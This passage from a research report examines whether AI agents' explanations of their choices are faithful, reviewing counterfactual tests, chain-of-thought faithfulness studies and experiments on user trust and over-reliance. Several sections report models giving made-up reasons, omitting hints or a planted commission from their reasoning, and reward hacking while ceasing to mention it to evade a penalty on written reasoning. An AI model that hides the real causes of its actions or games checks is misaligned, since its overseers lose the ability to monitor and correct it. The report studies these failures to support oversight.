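| The director's death | *The Subterraneans* | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| The football season | *The Subterraneans* | *Nootrukku Nooru* |

The model changes its choice only when the missing fact is added to the profile of *The Hole in the Wall*, the film it had rejected for lacking that fact. The stated reason therefore seems to have affected the choice. It was still a poor reason, because the film is not one of the two in the question. The model should have rejected it whatever its profile contained, so the new choice is a mistake.

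### How often the missing fact mattered

The main experiment covered 1,264 cases like this one, in three parts. Three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), answered questions with four candidates and then questions with six. Another group of three, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, answered questions with four candidates.

Rastogi compared two edits by counting the cases in which only one of them moved the model's choice to the edited candidate. For the first group with four candidates, adding the missing fact moved the choice in 25 cases where adding the irrelevant sentence did not, and the reverse happened in 7. Dividing 25 by 7 gives an odds ratio of 3.57, with a 95% interval from 1.54 to 8.26. An odds ratio of 1 would mean the two edits worked equally often.

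The table gives all the odds ratios, with the two counts in brackets. An asterisk marks a result that is still statistically significant after correction for twelve comparisons.

| Comparison | First group, four candidates | Second group, four candidates | First group, six candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, both added to the rejected candidate | 3.57* (25, 7) | 1.67 (10, 6) | 2.13 (32, 15) |
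| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, both added to an unmentioned candidate | 2.83 (17, 6) | 3.25 (13, 4) | 4.40* (22, 5) |
| Missing fact, added to the rejected or an unmentioned candidate | 1.89 (34, 18) | 0.83 (15, 18) | 2.04* (51, 25) |
| Irrelevant sentence, added to the rejected or an unmentioned candidate | 2.11 (19, 9) | 1.22 (11, 9) | 4.00* (36, 9) |

Before that correction, the result of 3.57 stays significant at the 5% level when Rastogi leaves out any one of the three models, but it didn't replicate in the second group of models. Their choices changed in so few cases that the experiment can't show whether the missing fact affected their choices less or there was too little data to detect the effect. All three were also built on Alibaba's Qwen models, so they are a narrow sample.

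The 25 cases are only about 7% of the cases Rastogi could compare in that part. In roughly 350 others, adding the missing fact and adding the irrelevant sentence either both changed the choice or neither did. This doesn't prove that the stated reasons in those cases were false. Suppose the train program rejected the slower train both because its page didn't mention refunds and because it takes five hours. Adding a line about refunds might not change the booking, even though the lack of one was a real reason for the rejection.

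A changed choice also doesn't prove that the stated reason was real. The missing fact always came from another candidate's profile, while the irrelevant sentence nearly always came from elsewhere in the collection, so the two sentences differed in more than whether they supplied the missing fact. For example, the missing-fact sentences read more naturally in their new profiles. Among the third of cases where the two sentences were most alike in how naturally they read, the odds ratio fell from 3.57 to 2.00 and was no longer significant. The odds ratio rose when Rastogi kept only cases where neither sentence mentioned another candidate, so mentions of other candidates don't explain the effect.

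A new date can also be evidence about the answer to the question. If a film's director died in 2010, the film may look like a better answer to a question about which film's director died later. Rastogi therefore separated out the questions about which event came first. In the first part of the experiment, the effect was larger on the remaining questions, with an odds ratio of 5.33 against 2.25, so date questions alone can't explain it.

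### When the position of a sentence matters more than its content

The experiment's strongest result concerns the models' choices rather than their stated reasons. With six candidates, the irrelevant sentence changed the choice in 36 cases when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate but not when added to the unmentioned one. The reverse happened in 9 cases. Adding a sentence about a football league to a rejected film's profile can therefore make a model pick that film.

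One possible explanation is that the rejected candidate was already closer to being chosen, so a smaller change may have been enough to make the model choose it. Before any edit, the models gave it an average probability of 14%, compared with 6% for the unmentioned candidate. Rastogi tried to check this with the 87 cases where the two probabilities were similar, but 85 of them came from a single model and the results were inconclusive.

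The same probabilities partly support the models' answers to "What alternatives did you consider?", because when a model names a rejected candidate, it tends to name one it gives a fairly high probability. It may therefore identify its runner-up correctly but give a made-up reason for rejecting it.

But the probabilities don't always match the choices. In the film example, the model gave *The Hole in the Wall* a probability of 5.5% before any edit, 7.9% with the missing fact and 8.9% with the irrelevant sentence about football. The football sentence raised the probability more, but only the missing fact changed the written answer. Rastogi tested three explanations for such mismatches and found no support for any.

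Measurement errors can also change the conclusions. In 17.1% of the replies that Rastogi could check, an early version of the study's software recorded the rejected candidate as the chosen one because the model had named both. Without the correction, the study would have reported six significant results instead of four.

### Reasons that the text contradicts

Some stated reasons are plainly false. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the model said a profile lacked something it contained. A user or a simple program can catch these errors without an experiment by looking for the supposedly missing fact. If the train agent says it rejected a ticket because the page doesn't mention refunds, but the page has a paragraph on refunds, the explanation is wrong. The agent may still have rejected the ticket for that reason if it misread the page, in which case the explanation would be faithful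 and would reveal a lack of competence.

In a pilot with 40 questions and three models, the models gave a reason for rejecting another candidate on 20.8% of the questions when they simply explained their choice, and on 72.5% when Rastogi asked for one directly. They may have rejected those candidates for the reasons they gave but not mentioned the reasons until asked, or they may have come up with them in response to the request. The pilot can't show which. But the share of reasons that the profile refuted was almost the same with or without the request, at 31.6% and 31.8%, so asking produced more reasons without making them less accurate.

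People also invent reasons for their choices. Rastogi cites a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues in which people picked the more attractive of two faces and then sometimes received the photograph they had turned down. At most 26% noticed, and the rest gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

This evidence does not show how often the strongest models give false reasons. Rastogi's models are far smaller than the leading ones of 2026 and were answering quiz questions rather than acting as agents. A stronger model would probably make fewer complaints that the text refutes, since avoiding them requires only careful reading, but it is less clear that its stated reasons would be its real ones. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that weak models' explanations were less faithful, but that beyond a modest level of ability, larger models' explanations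 were not reliably more faithful.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Reasoning that a language model writes before making a choice could affect that choice, but it can still leave out other influences. Researchers have tested for such omissions by planting an influence in the model's input and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models were then more likely to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their reasoning gave other reasons for choosing A and generally didn't mention the pattern.

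The same year, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues introduced errors into a model's written reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, it probably didn't depend on that reasoning.

Later models routinely write long chains of thought, and their training rewards them for reaching correct answers this way. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested two such models with questions that contained hints about the answer. When the models changed their answers to match a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

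An agent's reasoning could likewise leave out a commission, as the commission-driven train program's answer did. If the agent's instructions mention the commission, running the agent again without that line might show that the commission influenced its choice.

Chen and colleagues' figures apply only to cases where the hint changed the answer, and the models could reach that answer without writing about the hint. When a task is too hard to do without written reasoning, the model has to write out at least some of that reasoning, so the main cause of its answer may be harder to leave out.

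Training can also make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google found a training run in which a penalty for *reward hacking* had also been acting on the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score through a shortcut that doesn't do the task properly, such as making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault. A model that writes "I'll just make the test pass" can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it.

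The run mostly had the second effect. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a similar run where the penalty could not act on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning reward hacking about as often as before.

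It was a small run and not part of the training of any model Google released. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. But the comparison between the two runs is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention them less often, and this applies to explanations too. If a company penalises its train agent whenever it mentions commission, the agent may learn to leave commission out of its answers while still booking the same trains.

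OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. It measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write in it. The first ability lets a model leave more of its reasoning unwritten, and the second makes it easier for a model to write misleading reasoning. The researchers found that better basic training and some design changes improve the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase the second. They call both measures imperfect, and neither shows that a model is hiding anything.

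### Do the explanations help anyone predict the model?

Even an unfaithful explanation may help people predict an agent's behaviour, which is one of the tests that Langley and colleagues suggest. If the train agent says it avoids connections under ten minutes, a user should be able to predict what it will do with an eight-minute connection. Researchers call an explanation's usefulness for predicting behaviour in slightly different cases *counterfactual simulatability*.

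In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help people predict its answers. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and the answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. They then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question, first without an explanation from the model and then with one.

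With explanations, the volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The gain in accuracy is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. The explanations made people feel that they understood the model without making them much better at predicting it.

The volunteers' notes suggest that an explanation helps when it applies directly to the new question. For example, one explanation mentioned a national programme that gives eligible American pupils free or cheap school lunches, which a volunteer could use for a question about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Explanations were less useful when the new question changed a condition they hadn't covered, and they could also mislead. After reading one that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, a volunteer expected the model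 to judge police work dangerous and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

Hong and Roth also had two language models make the predictions. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. The models could decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often. They were also poor stand-ins for people, since they matched the volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time, and random guessing would match them half the time.

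Mayne and colleagues, who also used language models as the predictors, make a stronger case for explanations. Every tested model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the explanations contain real information about how a model decides, and they reached the same conclusion when they used the models' written reasoning instead of the explanations meant for users. Hong and Roth likewise found no clear advantage for reasoning written before the answer over explanations written after it.

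This is good evidence that such explanations are not empty. But an explanation can help someone predict a choice without giving its cause. If the commission-driven train program explains that it prefers direct trains, the user can predict most of its bookings correctly, because direct trains usually pay its maker a commission. She would be wrong only when the direct train paid no commission, and she might never see such a case.

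Even a justification that was not the real reason gives the user something to check and correct. If the agent cites something she doesn't care about, such as refunds, she can say so and have it choose again. But she needs the real reason to predict the agent's next booking or find out whose interests it serves.

### What tests would support relying on an explanation?

A model's general reputation is weak evidence that its explanations are faithful. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) found that faithfulness varied with both the model and the task. In one test, a model picks out the words that were important to its answer. The researchers then hide those words and check whether a fresh copy of the model can still give the same answer. A model might pass this test on film reviews and fail it on another kind of text, so a company that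 sells a train-booking agent needs to test it on train bookings.

Rastogi's method could be adapted for this with two changes. One is that the company should repeat each test many times. The models in that study always picked the most probable next piece of text, so they gave the same reply each time, but agents in everyday use often give different replies to the same prompt. *From Plausible to Actionable* warns against treating a single run as proof that an explanation is faithful or unfaithful.

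For example, suppose the agent often rejects the slower train because its page doesn't mention refunds. The company makes copies of the page and runs the agent 100 times on each:

| Line added to the slower train's page | Runs in which the agent books that train |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| "The seats are blue" | 11 |
| "This ticket is refundable" | 40 |

These invented results would be good evidence that refunds matter to the agent. If the refund line had produced only 12 bookings, the stated reason would look doubtful. The company should also add the lines to other trains' pages, because Rastogi found that position can matter more than content.

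The other change is for choices that have several reasons. The company should run the test when the two trains are otherwise nearly tied, for example by setting the slower train's fare at 51 euros. A real preference for refundable tickets should then be enough to change the booking. If the slower train is far worse in other ways, the agent may reject it whatever the train's page says about refunds.

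This test covers only the reasons that an agent gives. To find the ones it leaves out, the company or an outside auditor has to plant them, as Turpin and colleagues did. Either could add a commission to some trains, see whether the agent's bookings change, and count how often its explanations for the changed bookings mention the commission. An agent fails if it regularly changes its bookings and omits the commission, even if its statements about fares and journey times are accurate. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the test can cover only influences that someone has thought of.

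The company should also check that asking for explanations doesn't change the agent's choices. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites studies in which such requests made models less accurate, although Rastogi's models were right about 68% of the time with either form of request. If the agent books different trains when it has to explain itself, tests with explanations don't show how it behaves without them. The company should repeat the tests whenever it adopts a new model or trains the old one further. At Google, a test done before the training run would have missed most of the silent shortcuts that the model took afterwards.

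## Do contrastive answers help people judge an agent?

Even when an agent's stated reason is its real one, it helps the user only if she can do something with it. She might like the answer, trust the agent more, understand it better, make better decisions, learn to choose trains herself, or catch a bad booking. Researchers have measured all of these, usually in separate studies, and improving one often doesn't improve the others. Contrastive answers have led to more trust than full explanations and taught people more about a task than one-sided ones. There is much less evidence that they help people notice when an agent is wrong.

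### Preference and trust

Winikoff tested the explanations from his goal-plan trees on people recruited online. He kept 104 of 161 responses after removing those from people who failed attention checks or contradicted themselves about trust. Participants read about a robot that makes pancakes and a drone that helps search-and-rescue teams, in three scenarios each. One group saw full explanations, one saw contrastive explanations and one saw none. In the first scenario, the robot takes ingredients from a cupboard. The full explanation gives five reasons, including that the robot wants to make pancakes. The contrastive explanation is only that all the ingredients are at home.

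The table shows each group's median trust on a five-point scale.

| | Contrastive | Full | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.33 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.17 or 3.0 | 3.5 |

The paper is inconsistent about the scores for full explanations. It first gives 3.0 for the robot and 3.17 for the drone, and later swaps them. Contrastive explanations score higher either way, and both differences are statistically significant. But neither kind of explanation differed significantly from no explanation, so contrastive explanations may have raised trust or full ones may have lowered it. Winikoff suspects that overly long or complex explanations reduce trust.

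At the end, all participants compared the two explanations for each scenario. They preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios, had no clear preference in others, and preferred the full one in the two where the filter had removed a useful reason, such as the drone's low battery. Yet in those two scenarios, people who had received full explanations were less sure that the system had done the right thing than people who had received none. People's preferences are therefore a poor guide to how an explanation affects them. In Amitai and colleagues' study with simulated cars, many participants likewise ranked the most helpful format last.

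Both systems behaved sensibly throughout, so more trust was always the right response. The study can't show whether a contrastive answer would also raise trust in a drone that flew to the wrong place. In two scenarios, the full explanation mentions a task to guide a first responder, although the drone had agreed to deliver supplies, and Winikoff doesn't report whether anyone noticed the mismatch.

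### Understanding and decisions

In 2009, Lim, Dey and Avrahami showed people examples of a system's behaviour with automatically generated explanations, then tested how well they understood the system. Explanations of why it had done something improved understanding and trust. Explanations of why it had not done something else led to lower understanding, though people still performed adequately. This doesn't fit the idea that contrast always helps, but the researchers supplied the explanations, so a participant could be told why the system hadn't done something she had never expected it to do.

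Contrastive explanations may help more with some judgments than with others. Winikoff reports that *Towards Accountability* (Omeiza and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations of a self-driving car's behaviour. In that study, contrastive explanations did not improve people's understanding significantly more than plain "why" explanations, but they made people significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss. That is plausible, because blaming a driver involves comparing what the driver did with what they could have done.

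*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of people's decisions. Participants had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon. Each activity earned points, but there wasn't time for all 19. If a participant asked why the plan left out cooking dinner, the program could answer that dinner clashed with taking the children to their match, which told the participant what they would have to give up to include it.

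One group of 65 people chose questions from a fixed list and received answers built from templates. Another group of 66 could write their own questions or pick suggested ones, and language models translated between these people and the same planning software. The second group's plans scored an average of 20.8 out of 27 points and the first group's 20.5, which is not a significant difference. However, the second group rated the explanations as more helpful.

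In the conversation group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but there was no such link in the template group. Perhaps conversation helps people more when they make full use of it, or perhaps keen participants both ask more and plan better. The trial had no group without explanations, so it can't show that either version helped. Fouilhé and colleagues left that group out because an earlier study had already found explanations of such clashes more effective than none.

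### Learning to make the choice

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether contrastive explanations teach people to make better decisions on their own. Their participants chose exercises for fictional characters, such as Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The program produces an explanation in four steps:

1. A model of the task recommends an exercise, in this case pilates. This is the fact.
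2. A second model, trained on other people's unaided choices, predicts what a person would probably pick, in this case resistance training. This is the foil.
3. The program compares how well the two exercises suit Natalie's fitness, goals and preferences, and keeps only the differences.
4. A language model turns the differences into prose. Here it explains that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

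The analysis covered 628 people in five groups. Everyone answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The table shows how they did on the last five, adjusted for how well they did on the first five.

| Help on the middle 14 questions | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Recommendation with one-sided reasons | 39% |
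| Contrast with a randomly chosen exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first choice | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted human choice | 47% |

People who saw contrasts with the predicted choice learned significantly more than people who saw one-sided reasons. The difference was eight percentage points, or less than half a question on a five-question test. That is 0.35 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.60. While the AI was helping, the two groups had similar accuracy, at 56% with contrasts and 58% with one-sided reasons.

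It is less clear that the foil has to be the right one. The predicted foil beat the random one by 0.26 standard deviations, but this was only marginally significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues note that even a random exercise usually met some of the character's needs, so much of the benefit may come simply from comparing two reasonable options. Participants also judged their own progress poorly, since how competent they felt did not correlate with how much they learned.

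A user who learns what makes a good booking should be better at judging the next one, though the study tested people only immediately afterwards. It found no sign that contrasts helped them resist bad advice. The researchers made the AI give wrong recommendations on four of the 14 questions, and participants followed these 58% of the time, whether they saw one-sided reasons or a contrast with the predicted choice. Across the groups with AI help, people got 14% of those questions right, compared with 29% for people without it.

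The test put contrastive explanations at a disadvantage because whenever the recommendation was wrong, the foil was wrong too. In those cases, participants who saw a contrast were comparing two wrong options. Similarly, when the train program overlooks the 55-euro train, a correct comparison of the other two may leave the user more confident in a poor choice.

### Finding the cause of a fault

The best results for "why not?" questions come from studies of programmers debugging. Ko and Myers's Whyline lets a programmer ask why a program did or didn't do something, then works backwards through a record of the program's run to show the events responsible. *Designing the Whyline* (2004) compared similar debugging problems from user tests with and without the tool. The Whyline cut debugging time by a factor of nearly eight and helped programmers complete 40% more tasks. *Finding Causes of Program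 Output with the Java Whyline* (2009) tested programmers on two real bug reports. Those with the Whyline succeeded about three times as often as those with an ordinary debugger, and worked about twice as fast.

These gains are far larger than any in the studies of AI advice, but the programmers had the advantage of knowing that something was wrong, choosing their own questions, and getting answers from a record of what the program had done. A traveller whose ticket is for the wrong day is in a similar position if her agent keeps a good decision record, but she would have no reason to ask about a ticket that was valid but overpriced.

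### Do explanations make people accept wrong advice?

An agent that answers "why not?" is defending its choice, and a good defence can persuade people to accept a bad choice. Bansal and colleagues tested explanations of AI advice in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021). The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, according to a summary by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Accepting wrong advice is called *over-reliance*, and rejecting correct advice is called *under-reliance*.

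Mishra and colleagues' own experiment shows how easily over-reliance can be mistaken for an improvement. They asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from a language model that judged 75% of the listings correctly. Some participants saw only the model's overall verdict. Others also saw written explanations, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, or both.

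| What participants saw | Accepted correct advice | Accepted wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points |
| Separate verdicts and explanations as well | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points |

With the fuller display, people accepted more of both the correct and the incorrect advice, and the difference between the two acceptance rates barely changed. Their accuracy still rose, from 61.8% to 66.9%, because most of the advice was correct. Someone who accepted every verdict without reading anything would have scored 75%. In such a study, almost anything that makes people accept more advice will raise their accuracy.

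The separate verdicts did the clearest harm, reducing the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. People were swayed when the two verdicts agreed, although the researchers had chosen the listings so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Written explanations raised the acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could be chance, so the explanations did no measurable harm but didn't help people catch errors either.

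Other kinds of explanation have done better. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues compared highlighted features with examples of similar cases in two tasks, and only the examples improved people's overall performance. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites a study in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was unreliable. An explanation seems most likely to help when the user can check it. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's reliance depends more on whether they can verify a claim than on whether they receive an explanation. For example, a user can check in a minute whether the other train costs 60 euros, but not whether the direct train offers better overall value.

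Checking takes effort, and people may reasonably decide that it isn't worth it. One remedy is to make them think before they see the advice, for example by asking them to decide first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Kornowicz notes in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) that these designs reduced over-reliance but did not improve overall performance. People also liked them less.

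Contrastive explanations may cancel out this benefit. When Buçinca and colleagues had people choose an exercise first and then explained why the AI's choice was better, people over-relied on the AI as much as they did with one-sided reasons. They suggest that the explanations were more persuasive because they addressed each person's own choice. Addressing that choice makes a contrastive answer relevant, but it can also make the answer harder to resist when the agent is wrong.

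### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

Miller proposed a different approach, *evaluative AI*, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The program can rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it need not recommend a choice. The user decides which options to examine, and the program gives the evidence for and against each. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls the usual approach "recommend and defend".

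A train program that worked this way would let the user pick a train first, instead of recommending the direct one. If she picked the slower train, the program would show her that it costs 30 euros less but takes two hours longer. She would then decide for herself whether the saving was worth the extra time.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a program to help people judge whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. It measures how strongly a feature x supports a hypothesis h by its *weight of evidence*:

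woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

Suppose that 60% of high-priced houses are well built, compared with 20% of the others. For a well-built house, the weight of evidence for a high price is log 3, or about 1.1. Suppose the house is also old, which is true of 10% of high-priced houses and 40% of the others. Its age contributes log 0.25, or about −1.4. The sign shows whether a feature supports a high price (positive) or counts against it (negative), so the user can see that the evidence is mixed.

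The researchers divided 302 people into three groups and had each person assess 12 houses. The program predicted the wrong price band for half of the houses. One group saw the prediction with the evidence for it, and another saw the evidence for and against each of the three price bands but no prediction.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence on every option |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the program when it was wrong | 73.9% | 53.3% |
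| Disagreed with the program when it was right | 17.8% | 24.4% |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the probability people give and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. People with evidence on every option had significantly better Brier scores and took no longer. A third group saw the evidence for the program's prediction without being told what the prediction was. When the program was right, they disagreed with it 41.3% of the time, apparently because they couldn't tell what the evidence was for.

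The value of this trade depends on how often the program is right. In this experiment it was right only half the time, which favours any method that makes people follow it less. If the rates in the table stayed the same for a program that was right 90% of the time, people with evidence on every option would follow about two fewer wrong predictions in 100 decisions but reject about six more correct ones. The two effects would balance if the program were right about 76% of the time. The rates might well change with a better program, but the result doesn't show that people should use evaluative AI with a highly reliable agent.

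The evidence can also mislead people. For one house, it pointed most strongly to a medium price, but the correct answer was high. In a follow-up study where people explained their decisions, everyone who saw evidence on all the options chose medium.

Kornowicz found no benefit in a test with 375 people. Participants used 20 facts, such as age and education, to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Five groups received different kinds of help.

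| Help | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Recommendation with evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, always shown | 0.185 | 56 |
| Evidence for and against, shown on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score were not statistically significant. Kornowicz used the last group to represent Miller's proposal, and it was significantly slower than the group with only a recommendation. About 63% of its members opened both sides of the evidence every time. When asked how they had decided, they mentioned an average of 1.6 facts about the individuals, compared with 3.1 for people without AI. They may have relied on the program for some of their reasoning even though it gave no recommendation.

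The two experiments conflict less than they first seem to. Le and colleagues showed evidence by default, so the closest match in Kornowicz's study is the group that always saw it. That group also scored better than the group with a recommendation and evidence, though the difference could be chance. With four estimates per person, the study could easily have missed a small benefit. Making people ask for the evidence may be a worse design than showing it.

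Doctors sometimes do better with a plain recommendation than with less directive advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Physicians who saw one recommended treatment made the best choice in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.9% for those who saw two or three options to consider and 42.9% for those who saw options to avoid. Only the difference between the group that saw one recommendation and the group that saw options to avoid was significant, and no group did significantly better than physicians without AI, who scored 47.1%.

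The single recommendations were poor, and physicians who always followed them would have scored 31.8%. When the advice was bad, physicians often chose a similar but better treatment instead. A few said that the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient. This suggests that a recommendation doesn't necessarily stop experts from using their own judgment, but the study varied how directive the advice was and did not test evidence for and against each option. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), clinicians liked a clear recommendation but worried about the legal consequences of overruling one.

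Evaluative AI makes more sense for the few decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse than for everything an agent does. People use an agent so that they don't have to make every decision, and a user who weighs the evidence on each train is doing much of the agent's job. The train program could book ordinary tickets by itself, but set out the evidence for and against a non-refundable one before buying it.

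### How to measure calibrated trust

In most of these studies, people received advice before making a decision. Someone who delegates a booking must instead judge a choice the agent has already made. A study of calibrated trust should therefore let people use both agents that deserve their trust and agents that don't.

Suppose each participant receives 20 train bookings from a sound agent and 20 from a faulty one, in random order. For each booking, she can keep the ticket or spend time looking for a better one, and her bonus depends on the result. The faulty agents would include the four described earlier (with a wrong aim, a false belief, a missed option or a misjudged outcome) and one that ranks trains by commission.

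The study would assign participants at random to one of four groups:

- no explanation
- a full explanation
- a contrastive answer about an alternative that the participant names
- a few reasons picked at random from the full explanation, as many as the contrastive answer contains

The last group is included because contrastive answers are shorter. People in Winikoff's study may have trusted the systems more because they had less to read, not because the reasons were the right ones.

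*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A single accuracy figure can't measure this, as these invented results show for a case where 75% of the bookings are good.

| | Good bookings kept | Bad bookings kept | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 60% | 70% |
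| Explanation A | 90% | 70% | 75% |
| Explanation B | 80% | 40% | 75% |

Explanations A and B lead to the same number of correct decisions, but A only makes people keep more tickets, both good and bad, while B helps them tell the good from the bad. If the agent got worse and fewer than half of the tickets it booked were good, people given explanation A would make fewer correct decisions than people given no explanation.

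Participants should also estimate how likely each booking is to be good. If their trust is well calibrated, about 80% of the bookings they rate as 80% likely to be good will be good. A trust questionnaire would show whether their feelings of trust match their actions, but it can't replace either measure.

Someone might reject a bad booking because she is suspicious of everything. The researchers should therefore ask participants who reject a booking what is wrong with it, and compare what they say with the planted fault. Contrastive answers should also help with some faults more than others. One that mentions the 60-euro fare should help people spot an out-of-date price but do little to reveal a train the agent missed. If contrastive answers help equally with every fault, they are probably just making people more cautious.

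Many studies ask people to decide before they see the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes how researchers can then distinguish someone who gives up a correct answer for wrong advice from someone who was wrong from the start. But they can't measure reliance when the first answer already matches the advice. With an agent, asking people to choose first would also undo the delegation being studied. A separate group could instead choose trains without an agent, to show how hard each trip is.

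Half the participants should learn after each trip whether a better train was available, because this feedback made a large difference in Jones and colleagues' experiment. Explanations matter most for users who never learn how good the booking was, so the researchers should report each half's results separately.

The study would need to be large, because the agent's errors are the most important cases and also the rarest. Mishra and colleagues collected 3,840 decisions, but only 960 involved wrong advice. Making half the bookings bad would provide more data on errors but might make participants unusually suspicious. It would be better to keep errors at a realistic rate and recruit more people.

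Besides counting kept and rejected tickets, the researchers should record which train each participant ends up on, its fare and journey time, and how long she spent checking the agent's work. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that measures such as trust and reliance can miss ways in which clinicians use AI successfully. The sepsis physicians, for example, improved poor advice rather than simply accepting or rejecting it.
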